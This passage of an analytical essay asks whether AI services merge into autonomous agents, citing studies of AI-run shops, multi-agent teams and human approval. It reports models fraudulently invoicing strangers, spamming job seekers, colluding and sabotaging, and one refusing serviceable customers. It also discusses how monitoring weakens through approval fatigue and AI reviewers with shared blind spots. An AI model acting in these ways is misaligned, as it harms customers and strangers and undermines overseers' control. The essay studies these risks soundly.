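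The real shops have mostly done badly. By September 2026 the San Francisco store had few customers and was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A café in Stockholm with an AI manager makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of those days the model costs at least as much to run as the café takes in, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026). Businesses like these can continue only while someone is willing to cover their losses, presumably for the sake of the experiment.

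An even broader instruction produced worse behaviour. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave each of seven models $300 and a computer and told it to make as much money as possible. One model invoiced strangers a total of $12,431 for work it had not done. Another collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them. In 72 hours the seven models earned nothing and cost nearly $3,200, mostly to run them. Almost all of them were idle most of the time, one for more than 40 hours straight.

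In December 2026 Andon Labs published a trial in which three leading models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The results after 77 hours, as given by Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, were:

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All fifteen businesses lost money, even before computing costs. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least because it did the least, and it turned away customers it could have served. It also filed 21 requests for human help. Claude Fable 5.2 found real buyers for funeral programmes and building-permit reports but spent too much on advertising. Three days is a short time to start a business, and many human founders would also have lost money.

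The models perform much better in simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* scores them on their bank balance after a simulated year of running a vending machine. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182. The models can evidently pursue profit through a long series of decisions when the market is simple enough, but real shops also have to attract customers who have no particular reason to come.

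Every successful sale in these trials went to someone outside the loop. The businesses could not grow by buying from themselves, and they would have closed quickly if their backers had stopped paying. For now, a shortage of customers limits these loops more than any rule does. That protection weakens as the models improve, and it would not apply to loops that sell mainly to each other.

### How long a task a model can finish

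METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 METR put the time horizon of the best models at about an hour and found that time horizons had been growing exponentially for several years. Newer models can complete considerably longer tasks.

A model's time horizon suggests how much work a person can hand over in one order. At a horizon of one hour, the model fails half the time on jobs that would take a person an hour, though it may finish them much faster than a person would. The horizon doesn't determine how long the model works unattended, because a loop of one-hour jobs can run for years. Under exponential growth, the amount of work per order rises quickly. Five doublings turn one hour into 32, so people who used to give a new order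 every hour could then give one every four working days.

Long loops also require more reliability than a 50 percent success rate provides. If a program does each day's job correctly 99 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, its chance of a year without a mistake is 0.99³⁶⁵, or less than 3 percent. A shop can survive most mistakes, so it matters more whether the program notices and repairs them. Luna's forgotten policy and the invoices for imaginary work suggest that programs are still worse at this than at finishing a single task.

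### Thermostats, subscriptions and endowments

Plenty of familiar things run for years without a new request, and few people would call them agents. Comparing them helps to show which features of a standing instruction matter:

| | Does it end by itself? | Does its budget grow with success? | Who chooses new tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | Nobody |
| Magazine subscription | No | No | Nobody |
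| Index fund | No | Yes | Nobody |
| Perpetual endowment | No | Yes | Human trustees |
| Shop program with a 10 percent cap | No | Yes | The program |

One commenter on *Tools want to become agents* discusses an air conditioner that cools rooms to 22°C whenever people are likely to be in them. It can run for decades on one setting, but the commenter does not consider it an agent because it never takes on new kinds of work. In the commenter's view, a robot doctor that treats whoever asks would also not be an agent until it started doing new kinds of work, such as setting up nutrition and clean-water programmes.

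A subscription adds a regular payment. If the reader loses interest but forgets to cancel, the publisher still prints and posts a magazine that nobody wants. This is a tiny case of production that no longer serves human wants, and it requires no intelligence. It stays small because the subscription buys one copy a month at a set price and cannot use the money to order anything else.

A budget that grows with success is not dangerous on its own. An index fund, for example, buys the shares in a published list, such as the 500 largest companies, and can reinvest the dividends. Its holdings may grow enormously without making it an agent, because a fixed rule determines what it buys. Its investors can also sell whenever they like.

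A perpetual endowment comes closest to the shop program. Suppose someone leaves $10 million for Latin scholarships. If the fund earns 6 percent a year after inflation and spends 4 percent, it will be worth more than $70 million in a century. The instruction will still create new tasks every year, and the founder will be dead and unable to cancel it. The endowment stays connected to living people because trustees choose the students and the students want the money. If software replaced the trustees and could decide what else to fund, the endowment would be an autonomous agent with a growing budget and no living client.

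### Limits that can end the loop

A standing instruction becomes bounded again if it expires, has a fixed total budget or needs fresh authorisation. If the shop program's permission expired after 90 days, the percentage cap could rise to at most $245 a day, and total spending could not exceed about $14,500. A total budget of $10,000 would run out after 100 days under the fixed cap or about 70 days under the percentage cap. A total budget is useful if growth is the concern, because it runs out sooner when the program spends more.

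These limits fail if the program can reset them. A budget that refills on the first of each month limits the rate of spending but not the total, and an expiry date that software can postpone doesn't ensure that the program stops. The power to renew has to stay with someone outside the automated process. AP2's signature screen, which no language model may control, is a good example of how to do this. The order should also specify what happens at the end to leases, staff, stock and any money left over. Otherwise, closing the shop may cost the shopkeeper more than renewing the permission.

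By the time the permission expires, the shop may have employees, regular customers and two years left on its lease. Renewal can then become a formality, partly because stopping would harm people the owner knows, while continuing requires only a signature. The program can also influence the decision by drafting the terms. Under AP2, the shopping agent drafts the mandate that the user signs, and a user who sees only that draft may never consider a smaller budget or a different use for the money.

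This problem grows as instructions accumulate. Someone with 50 standing instructions that each expire monthly faces 600 renewals a year, and few people have time to review that many carefully. Another AI system could review the requests instead. Anthropic tried this kind of review when it gave its shopkeeper an AI chief executive, whose approval was supposed to be required for all financial decisions. The executive refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many.

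Some of those approvals may have been reasonable, so the ratio alone doesn't prove that the executive approved requests without scrutiny. But the executive also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, giving up revenue it was supposed to protect. Anthropic notes that both systems ran on the same model and shared many of the same blind spots. Requiring a second system's approval adds little protection if that system would have made the same request.

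Renewal is more meaningful if the instruction ends when nobody responds to the renewal request. The request could also include a report, from someone other than the program, on what the program has spent, who bought its products and what it plans to do next. But stopping by default would be a poor rule for some services. A hospital that orders medicine automatically cannot let the supply lapse because a manager is on holiday. It would do better to renew the order automatically, keep the budget fixed and have someone check regularly that patients still need the medicine.

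## Whether separate services merge into unified agents

The shopkeeper's program became an agent because it kept restarting, but separate services could also become an agent by merging. If one system could translate contracts, design bridges and restock shops, Drexler's economy of separate services might be temporary.

"Merging" can mean three things. Services share weights when one model, with one set of learned parameters, does many jobs. They share control when one process decides what they all do, and they share ownership when one company supplies them.

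### Weights, control and ownership

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise patient records, and a toy company uses the same model to write the text on a box. The two jobs use the same weights and may run on the same chip, but each has its own instructions, data and end. A general model can therefore do one bounded job at a time for millions of clients without pursuing any aim of its own across them.

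One program can control several AI services while their weights stay separate. For example, a travel program might direct a weather forecaster, a booking system and a payment service that three rival companies built in different ways. Services can also have the same owner without sharing control or weights, as when one conglomerate owns a bank and a film studio whose software has nothing in common.

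| What the services share | What changes | What can stay separate |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The same errors turn up in every job | Clients, instructions and budgets |
| Control | One process chooses the next task | Models and suppliers |
| Ownership | One company sets the terms | Models, tasks and the processes that direct them |

Shared weights still make it harder for AI systems to check one another independently. Drexler considers diversity among AI systems essential for such checks, and the AI chief executive that supervised Anthropic's shopkeeper did not provide one because the two shared weights. An economy that relied on two or three models could have very few independent checks, even if it had millions of separate services.

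### Why Drexler sees little value in general agents

Drexler argues that general agents would offer "no compelling value" to the people who pay for AI. Customers and governments want particular results, such as a safe drive home, a spacecraft design or a proof. Commercial and military competition rewards those results. If services can deliver all of them, buyers have no further reason to pay for a self-directed machine.

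Part of this argument is true by definition. Drexler uses "comprehensive" in comprehensive AI services to mean effectively the same as "general" in artificial general intelligence. So anyone who says that only a general agent could do some task is denying that services can be comprehensive. Most of the dispute is about whether separate services would do the same tasks as well or as cheaply as a unified agent, which the definition can't settle.

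Drexler has several reasons to expect services to stay separate. No single service needs every competence. A car that talks to its passengers needs vision, planning and speech, but it doesn't need to fold proteins. Developers can also test a component in many settings and reuse it once they trust it. The same component would be harder to test inside an agent with its own goals, because the agent might have a reason to deceive the testers.

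Very different skills also need to exchange little information. Driving and witty conversation require different inputs, outputs and measures of success, so Drexler doubts that training one undifferentiated system is the best way to produce both. He also expects linked but distinct components to handle rare events better. A system trained only on road data would rarely encounter examples of a child chasing a ball, which is common on playgrounds, so a self-driving car would work better if it could use a separate model of how people behave.

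Drexler argues that a single agent seems simpler than a large set of services only because its mechanism is hidden. To improve itself, the agent would have to contain the equivalent of all automated AI research. To be able to do any task, it would also need the equivalent of every service and a way to coordinate them.

The argument about training has held up poorly, because language models learned conversation, law and programming together, which Drexler acknowledged in 2023. The argument about testing has held up better, because a developer can check a translator against known translations but cannot check a general model against everything clients might ask of it.

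### Ngo's dilemma

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. A service that could plan a country's whole electricity supply would need much of the judgement that makes an agent dangerous. Services that each managed one transformer would be fairly safe, but something would still have to coordinate them to keep the supply reliable.

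Many tasks also do not divide neatly. While writing his critique, Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that changed as he wrote, so he could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He accepts that an advanced system might have modules, but he expects those whose roles emerge in training to outcompete those whose roles people can specify or even understand. If any useful piece of computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and the combination would be as dangerous as any other agent.

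Drexler replies that good components usually follow the natural structure of a task, which people can identify. Large engineering projects support his view, since no one at an aircraft manufacturer understands the whole aircraft. Ngo's essay supports the opposing view. The question is how much of the economy consists of work that divides into such components and how much does not.

Ngo also points out that people reuse the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need similar faculties, it is cheaper to build them once, and a system that learns new tasks quickly saves the cost of retraining. This is a strong argument for shared weights but a weaker one for shared control, because a company can rent the same model to many clients who each give it their own instructions.

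Ngo's warning about the orchestrator, which he calls an "overseer", does concern control. A service that combines others to do any new task would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to work for long periods to carry out and monitor complicated plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use every service under it to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would also build the orchestrator out of bounded services. They would then disagree about how well it could compete with one trained as a single system.

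### Shah's pattern of replacement

Rohin Shah expected integrated systems to replace structured ones task by task. At any given time, the hardest tasks that AI can do require several components that people have connected. As training improves, one integrated system learns to do the same task better, and people start using structured systems for something harder. On this view, Drexler is right about the hardest tasks and Ngo is right about tasks that have become routine, so services would not fully merge as long as harder tasks remained.

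Drexler's case for reusable components is a reason to expect services to stay separate. A well-tested vision system can work in a car, a factory and a hospital, so it may stay in use even after an integrated system does one of those jobs better. But reuse also favours general models, since a model that can do all three jobs is even more reusable.

### Gwern's argument from intelligence

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents should outperform tools even at answering questions, because an agent can choose how to find the answer. It can decide which parts of a document to focus on, how long to compute, which examples to learn from and which experiment to run next. Researchers who check a medical trial's results as they arrive, for example, can sometimes stop it after treating a fraction of the patients a fixed plan would require.

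Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof. Let A be everything an agent may do, T the smaller set of things a tool may do, and V(a) the value of the result of doing a. Then

max V(a) over A ≥ max V(a) over T

because the agent can always restrict itself to T. The inequality assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps. It also compares only the best possible agent with the best possible tool, so it leaves out the cost of building them and the harm that a bad choice could do.

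Developers have followed much of Gwern's advice, and coding systems that search, run tests and revise their work are more useful than systems that only suggest code. But choosing an experiment is different from choosing a goal. A system running the medical trial may select which patients to enrol next but not switch to another disease. A bounded service can therefore have most of the advantages Gwern describes if its task, budget and deadline stay fixed.

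Those limits then matter more, because a system that learns from experiments can nearly always propose another. Gwern separately argues that people slow machines down, but that argument concerns human approval and does not require services to merge.

### General models that direct specialists

The prediction that services would share model weights came true most clearly. Specialised models remain in use, however, where the data are unlike ordinary text. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes a general model that took just under four weeks to speed up more than 30 specialised biology models, by a factor of about four on average. In an earlier project, with a budget of up to $10,000 per target, Claude designed proteins by orchestrating existing design and prediction models rather than making the specialised predictions itself.

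This arrangement keeps the tested, narrow components that Drexler wanted and puts a broadly capable orchestrator above them, as Ngo expected.

A small model can also direct larger ones. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes training an orchestrator with eight billion parameters to call search engines, specialised models and general models such as GPT-5. It scored 37.1 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions in many subjects, compared with 35.1 percent for GPT-5. It was also 2.5 times as efficient. On a test of using software functions, the orchestrator beat GPT-5 while calling that model in only about 40 percent of the steps.

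The result weakens Ngo's claim that an orchestrator needs a broad understanding of the world, since this one could rely on other models for most of its knowledge. But the orchestrator depended on large general models, so the result does not show that small specialists can replace them. Much stronger models have also since superseded GPT-5.

The small orchestrator had to be trained to delegate. When Su and colleagues just told existing models to orchestrate, GPT-5 passed most of the work to its smaller version, GPT-5-mini, while the small model Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5. Training corrected this by rewarding correct answers, low cost, speed and use of the tools the user preferred. The rewards for low cost and speed, along with a limit of 50 turns per task, made the orchestrator a bounded service.

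### Training the orchestrator on the whole task

Developers have begun to train orchestrators on longer jobs as well. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, whose orchestrator can direct up to 100 sub-agents through 1,500 steps. A sub-agent is a system that receives one part of the job. The training reward is

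r = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

The main term, r_perf, measures how well the system did the task. The other two, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, reward working in parallel and finishing. A separate measure counts only the steps that delay the final result, so the orchestrator gains nothing by starting sub-agents that do no useful work.

One of the protections Shah saw in connecting a planner to an executor was that nobody had trained the pair as a whole. Training an orchestrator on the final result removes that protection. But the orchestrator is still trained to finish a specific task, and even a task of 1,500 steps ends. Ngo's warning would apply more fully to an orchestrator that learned to keep a business growing for years.

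### One agent against several

By 2025 researchers could measure how much is lost when several systems divide a task. They usually call these systems "agents", although most do one job and stop. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and design. In one kind, members worked independently. In the other three, they reported to an orchestrator, talked to each other, or did both. The single agent and the teams had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

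The changes below are relative to the single agent's score:

| Task | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | above 45% for most models | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

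Financial analysis gained from using several agents because they could study filings, news and other sources at the same time, which fits Drexler's case for specialised components. In Minecraft, a single agent could build a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Only the crafting required an agent. The Minecraft results fit well with Ngo's complaint that many tasks don't divide.

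Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could do more than 45 percent of a task. This fits Shah's pattern, because as models improve, they cross that threshold on one task after another, and teams that used to help become a waste of money. The threshold is only a tendency, since the best team still gained a little on office tasks. Their statistical model explained about 37 percent of the variation in performance, though it correctly predicted the best design for 87 percent of the combinations they had held back for testing.

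Teams with an orchestrator also contained mistakes better. Independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and teams with an orchestrator 4.4 times, on a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. Failure rates differed much less, at roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's rate. An orchestrator helps partly because it checks each result before using it, so efficiency can be a reason to concentrate control.

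#### When summaries lose information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a mathematical reason to prefer one agent. Let Y be the correct answer, C all the information a single agent has, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; X) is the mutual information, a measure of how much X reveals about Y. Summaries of a police file, for example, can't contain more evidence about the culprit than the file itself. An ideal reader of the whole file would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of the summaries.

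Unlike ideal readers, real models overlook facts in long documents, so a team that filters or checks the material can outperform a single agent. The inequality also applies only when the team starts from the same information as the single agent. It doesn't cover a team that collects new facts in parallel, as the financial analysts did.

Tran and Kiela tested the argument on questions that require several linked facts. They gave one agent and five kinds of team the same budget of thinking tokens, the word fragments a model generates while it works toward an answer. The single agent matched or beat the teams at every budget except the smallest. At 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, it scored 29 percent on average, against 37 percent for teams that debated. At 500 tokens it scored slightly higher than the debaters, 39 percent to 38, with only one call to the model.

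#### Teams that spend more

In a wider comparison, most teams of agents scored lower than a single agent, even when allowed to use more tokens. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested six published team designs and one single agent, all using GPT-4.1, on ten tests of reasoning, coding and other skills. The single agent averaged 76.65 percent. One team reached 79.70 percent, and the other five trailed the single agent by 1.71 to 8.76 points. One of those five, ChatEval, used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent.

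Discussion sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Among 371 arithmetic problems on which Fu and colleagues could compare ChatEval's first and last answers, 36 answers went from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right. The ranking of the designs also depended on the task. On a test that involved searching the web and inspecting files, a team called Jarvis scored 46.67 percent, against 37.58 percent for the single agent, and used about 28 percent fewer tokens. The design that had won on the ten tests fell slightly behind the single agent here. The web and file results come from a single run, and GPT-4.1 is an old model by 2026 standards.

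More recent models vary greatly as orchestrators. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on 400 problems. The orchestrator had to delegate all the work and could not see part of the task. GPT-5.4 did best, averaging 50.5 percent, but it solved only 10 percent of the problems that required finding the cause of a technical failure. Models were better at dividing and assigning work than at combining the results.

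Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 33.1 percent as an orchestrator and 23.8 percent on its own. As an orchestrator it could call on other models, and Gao and colleagues did not hold spending equal, so the gain cannot be attributed to dividing the work alone. It did worse as an orchestrator than on its own at downloading batches of files.

### A thousand agents and one theorem

Large teams have also done work that no single system had done. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), a researcher wanted to see whether Claude could make progress, and Claude then worked largely on its own for 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

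Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that dozens of agents did this work under one researcher. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The Prove2Me platform solved this with a shared map that linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on. Any agent could divide a statement further, and others could look up which pieces were ready to work on.

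Two months later Anthropic repeated the proof with 1,000 agents, without the platform or a researcher to steer them. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, which claimed tasks and shared notes in an ordinary database. The team took 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. It had a head start because, Martin reports, the agents received 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the approach and 47 lemmas from the September proof.

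This history supports Shah's pattern only in part. A better model made the special platform unnecessary, so some of the structure people had built was no longer needed. But the team grew about tenfold or more. With 1,000 agents, there would have been 499,500 possible conversations if every pair had needed to talk directly, so some central means of coordination was hard to avoid.

Most work would not support such a large team. In an experiment on building web applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose beyond that, while total use kept growing as agents were added. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains in ability. Formal mathematics suits large teams unusually well because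 a computer can check each piece and confirm that the pieces fit together. These checks do much of the work of combining results, which was the orchestrators' weakest skill in *SwarmBench*.

Teams of agents also work better with a clear hierarchy. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they treat each other as tools, sending a definite request and getting back a definite result, but have trouble working as long-lived equals with their own goals. This favours Drexler's services over a society of independent agents, but it also favours putting one process in charge.

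In the same experiments, groups of Claude agents colluded and committed sabotage. Drexler's argument that AI systems would find it hard to collude assumes a varied population, and agents from one family of models are much less varied. Their shared weights may weaken the protection against collusion that separate services were supposed to provide.

### Which merging could weaken the link to human demand

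The team of 1,000 agents was merged in every sense, since they ran on one model, took direction from one lead and belonged to one company. It was still a bounded service, because people had chosen the theorem, a proof checker could confirm when the work was done, and the team had limited time. The team's list of 60 statements gave the lead no reason to look for another theorem afterwards.

There is more evidence for shared weights than for other kinds of merging, but they matter least for decoupling, because a model that serves both a hospital and a toy company does not order anything for itself. Shared weights are an indirect danger. If a program that spends money and a program that reviews the spending have the same blind spot, production that nobody wants can continue for longer.

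Shared control matters more, but the experiments support it only within a single job. They show that an orchestrator can help when work divides well, but researchers supplied every task. An orchestrator that finds its own next task, as the shopkeeper's program did, would need a standing instruction and money as well as services to direct. Shops and businesses run by AI models come closer to this, but they mostly lose money.

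Suppose one orchestrator took over the mining firm, the robot maker and the builder that supplied each other in a ring. While the firms were separate, every order was a sale with a price, which accountants could record and a manager might question. After the merger, the orchestrator would assign tasks instead, and national accounts would show one company investing in itself. Outsiders would find the ring harder to detect, though an inspector inside the company might find it easier if the orchestrator kept a complete record of who assigned each task and why.

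Ownership determines who may read that record and who may cancel the instruction. A company that owns the model, the orchestrator and the data centre can also order work from itself without a customer, as long as it has the money.

Developers can restrict an orchestrator without giving up the benefits of a team of agents. *SwarmResearch* (2026) tested an orchestrator that could only choose which earlier line of work a sub-agent should continue. It could not write the sub-agent's instructions or contribute ideas. A weaker model struggled even with this limited job. A business could restrict spending in a similar way by letting the orchestrator choose freely among services but allowing only the paying client to open a new project or raise the budget of an existing one.

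## How much human approval survives faster AI

If only the paying client may open a project or raise its budget, an orchestrator sometimes has to wait for the client to answer. This is a human approval step, where work stops until a person accepts, changes or rejects it. People use such steps to catch mistakes and to decide whether they want the result. Both uses take human time, which remains scarce as machines get faster.

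### The cost of waiting for a person

Suppose that a job takes 60 minutes of work and 5 minutes of approval. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the fraction of the original time spent on the part that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. In this job p is 60/65. If AI does the work 100 times faster, the work takes 36 seconds and the whole job takes 5.6 minutes, so the job is about 12 times faster than before. Without the approval step, the job would be about 108 times faster.

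| Speed of the work | Speed-up with approval | Speed-up without approval | Approval's share of total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a person | 1 | 1.1 | 8% |
| 10 times faster | 5.9 | 10.8 | 45% |
| 100 times faster | 11.6 | 108 | 89% |
| 1,000 times faster | 12.8 | 1,083 | 99% |

With approval, the job can never become more than 13 times faster. Removing the approval step saves little time while people do the work, but once AI does the work 1,000 times faster, removing it makes the whole job more than 80 times faster. The incentive to remove the reviewer therefore grows as AI speeds up, even though the review takes no longer than before.

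Hiring more reviewers lets a company approve more jobs at once, but each job still waits five minutes and each approval still costs five minutes' pay. Approving several jobs together works better, although the reviewer sees less of each one. If five minutes of approval covers a plan for ten jobs, the ten jobs take 11 minutes instead of 650, which is 59 times faster.

### Gwern on trading and chess

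Gwern uses Amdahl's law in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* to argue that human approval will tend to disappear. If a person accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, the system can never run more than twice as fast while that person remains, however good the software becomes. A rival could replace the person with a program that has worse judgement and still outperform the original system, because speed matters so much in this market. Removing people also creates a risk that they can't work out what has gone wrong before losses mount. Gwern's example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that suffered huge losses from faulty software in 2012.

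In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, human choices eventually made the results worse. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, weaker players could win by choosing among moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, by Gwern's account, players increasingly lost because of their own mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game.

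Choosing from a machine's suggestions was thus a useful skill in chess for only a few years. But chess and trading both have a settled measure of success, so a person can contribute only skill or speed. A couple planning a kitchen also contributes a preference, which even a better designer would still need to know.

Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but claims that the pressure to remove people will remain.

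### Drexler on tactics and strategy

Drexler accepts the speed argument for tactical choices, such as those in trading and missile defence, but not for strategy. People have planned and revised American nuclear strategy over decades, yet the strategy includes an extremely fast counterstrike. People can therefore choose a plan slowly even if it must be carried out quickly.

The arithmetic supports Drexler as long as strategies last. A week of deliberation over a plan that lasts a year takes up about 2 percent of the plan's life. If rivals with faster AI make the plan obsolete within a month, the same week takes up nearly a quarter. Drexler replies that leaders with excellent advice should rarely face surprises that require a new strategy at machine speed, and that people can approve strategies that allow great flexibility in an emergency. That would work, but it turns the approval into a standing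 instruction, with the same risk of becoming outdated.

Tactical decisions can also add up to a strategy. A supermarket chain might let AI set each day's prices and regard this as a tactical matter. Thousands of small changes could turn the chain into an expensive shop for wealthy customers without its directors ever choosing that. To keep control of the strategy, they would have to review the combined effect of the changes.

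Drexler then argues that an AI able to make excellent decisions can instead offer excellent options. People seldom reduce everything they care about to one score, so he suggests judging the options by whether they are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative is better in one respect without being worse in another. He argues that choosing need not be slow, because a leader under time pressure could scan the options and "make a quick, gut choice".

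### Whether choosing from a menu is a decision

Suppose an AI considers 1,000 workable plans for a city's hospitals and shows the mayor three. Picking one plan out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000), and the mayor's choice among three takes about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3). By this measure, the AI makes more than four fifths of the decision.

But the number of bits in a choice does not show how much the choice matters. If one plan keeps small clinics open, another builds a single large hospital and the third pays for care at home, the mayor decides what kind of health care the city will have. But the AI has already made that decision if the plans differ only in where to put the car park. Drexler's rule does not prevent this, because three nearly identical plans can all be Pareto-optimal. To have control, the mayor needs options that really differ and the ability to reject all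 of them.

When a mayor chooses by gut, the mayor's authority survives better than the mayor's judgement. If all the options are excellent, a hasty choice does little harm, but a random choice would do almost as well. A chief executive who adds nothing to the plans could stay in office by signing them.

Drexler argues that leaders will want to keep their authority because delegating higher-level decisions brings more risk and less benefit. He makes an exception for AI that people strongly trust to choose as they would. A long record of good advice could create that trust but also leave leaders less able to judge the advice. Gwern compares overseers in this position to drivers who follow satellite navigation and gradually lose the ability to correct it.

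### When checking costs more than doing

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu model an economy in which AI can do far more work than people can afford to check. The cost of automating a task is

c_A = H / (K × (A + P))

H measures how complex and uncertain the task is, K is the amount of computing, A is public knowledge and P is a company's private knowledge. If computing and knowledge both double, the cost falls to a quarter. The cost of verifying the result is

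c_H = w × t / E

where w is an expert's wage, t is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was good, and E is the expert's experience. A programmer learns about some errors in milliseconds, but an investor in a new company may wait years. Experience makes checking faster and also raises the wage. An expert with twice the experience who charges three times as much makes checking 50 percent more expensive. Cheaper computing does not directly lower any of these terms.

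Companies automate a task when AI costs less than the human wage, and people check it when the check costs less than it is worth. The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI can affordably do minus the share that people can affordably check. If these shares are 60 and 40 percent, the gap is 20 percentage points.

Unchecked work may still be good, so the model counts only the part that departs from what people intended:

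X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L

L is total AI labour, s is the share of it that people can verify, and τ measures how closely the AI follows human intent, from 0 to 1. With 100 units of AI labour, 40 percent of it verifiable and τ at 0.9, X is 6 units. If AI labour grows tenfold and nothing else changes, X grows to 60. In the model, τ also falls as the measurability gap widens.

This output uses real resources that people could have consumed or invested:

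change in capital = Y − C − X − δK_G

Y is total output, C is human consumption and δK_G is the wear on existing capital, K_G. If output is 100, consumption is 70 and wear is 10, the economy can add 20 units of capital when X is zero and none when X is 20, although recorded output is the same. In the paper's "Hollow Economy", X grows so large that the real value of output to people collapses.

X measures decoupling almost directly. One of the paper's examples is a tutoring program that raises its satisfaction scores by giving students the answers. The paper is mainly about autonomous agents, but a bounded service could cause the same loss by meeting its specification without doing what the client wanted.

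Two further processes reduce people's ability to check AI output. Companies automate the junior jobs in which future experts would have learned, and corrections by today's experts become training data for the systems that replace them. Besides shared means of checking and liability for harm, the paper proposes tools that let experts see what a system is doing without repeating its work, simulated practice for people who can no longer learn on the job, and tamper-resistant records of where an output came from.

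The theoretical model shows what follows if checking stays expensive, but doesn't estimate how fast the gap is growing in any real industry. The gap probably varies by field. In formal mathematics, for example, software can check a proof, so people mainly have to make sure that it proves the right statement.

### What users do when AI asks for approval

Coding agents provide unusually good data on approval because they can record each request and answer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They had partly switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping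 in. This removes the wait for approval, but it protects the user only if someone is watching and the damage is reversible.

In a separate sample of actions by many companies' agents, 73 percent appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on highly complex ones. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see every check its customers carried out.

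Claude Code users approve 97 percent of requests for permission to take an action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these actions are probably harmless, so the company tested whether people were reading the requests. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent, while an automated check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

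Testers stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, only six more than the automated check alone. The testers caught 5 percent of the commands that the automated check missed, compared with 15 percent of those it caught. Human reviewers may therefore add least where the software is weakest, but six commands are too few to support a firm conclusion.

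Anthropic began making the automated check the default in August 2026. Anthropic reports that business customers who use the check complete about 25 percent more code changes. The company was testing its own product, and people working on their own projects might have been more careful than paid testers. Still, a person who must answer hundreds of requests a day seems a weak safeguard.

Users respond very differently to plans, rejecting 39 percent of those Claude Code presents. They can often tell from a plan whether they want the result, even if they could not judge each command needed to produce it. This supports Drexler's view that people can keep the larger choices while machines take over the smaller ones. Approval of plans also matters more for decoupling, because an automated check can detect a command that would delete a database but not a user's loss of interest in the project.

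### AI systems that check other AI systems

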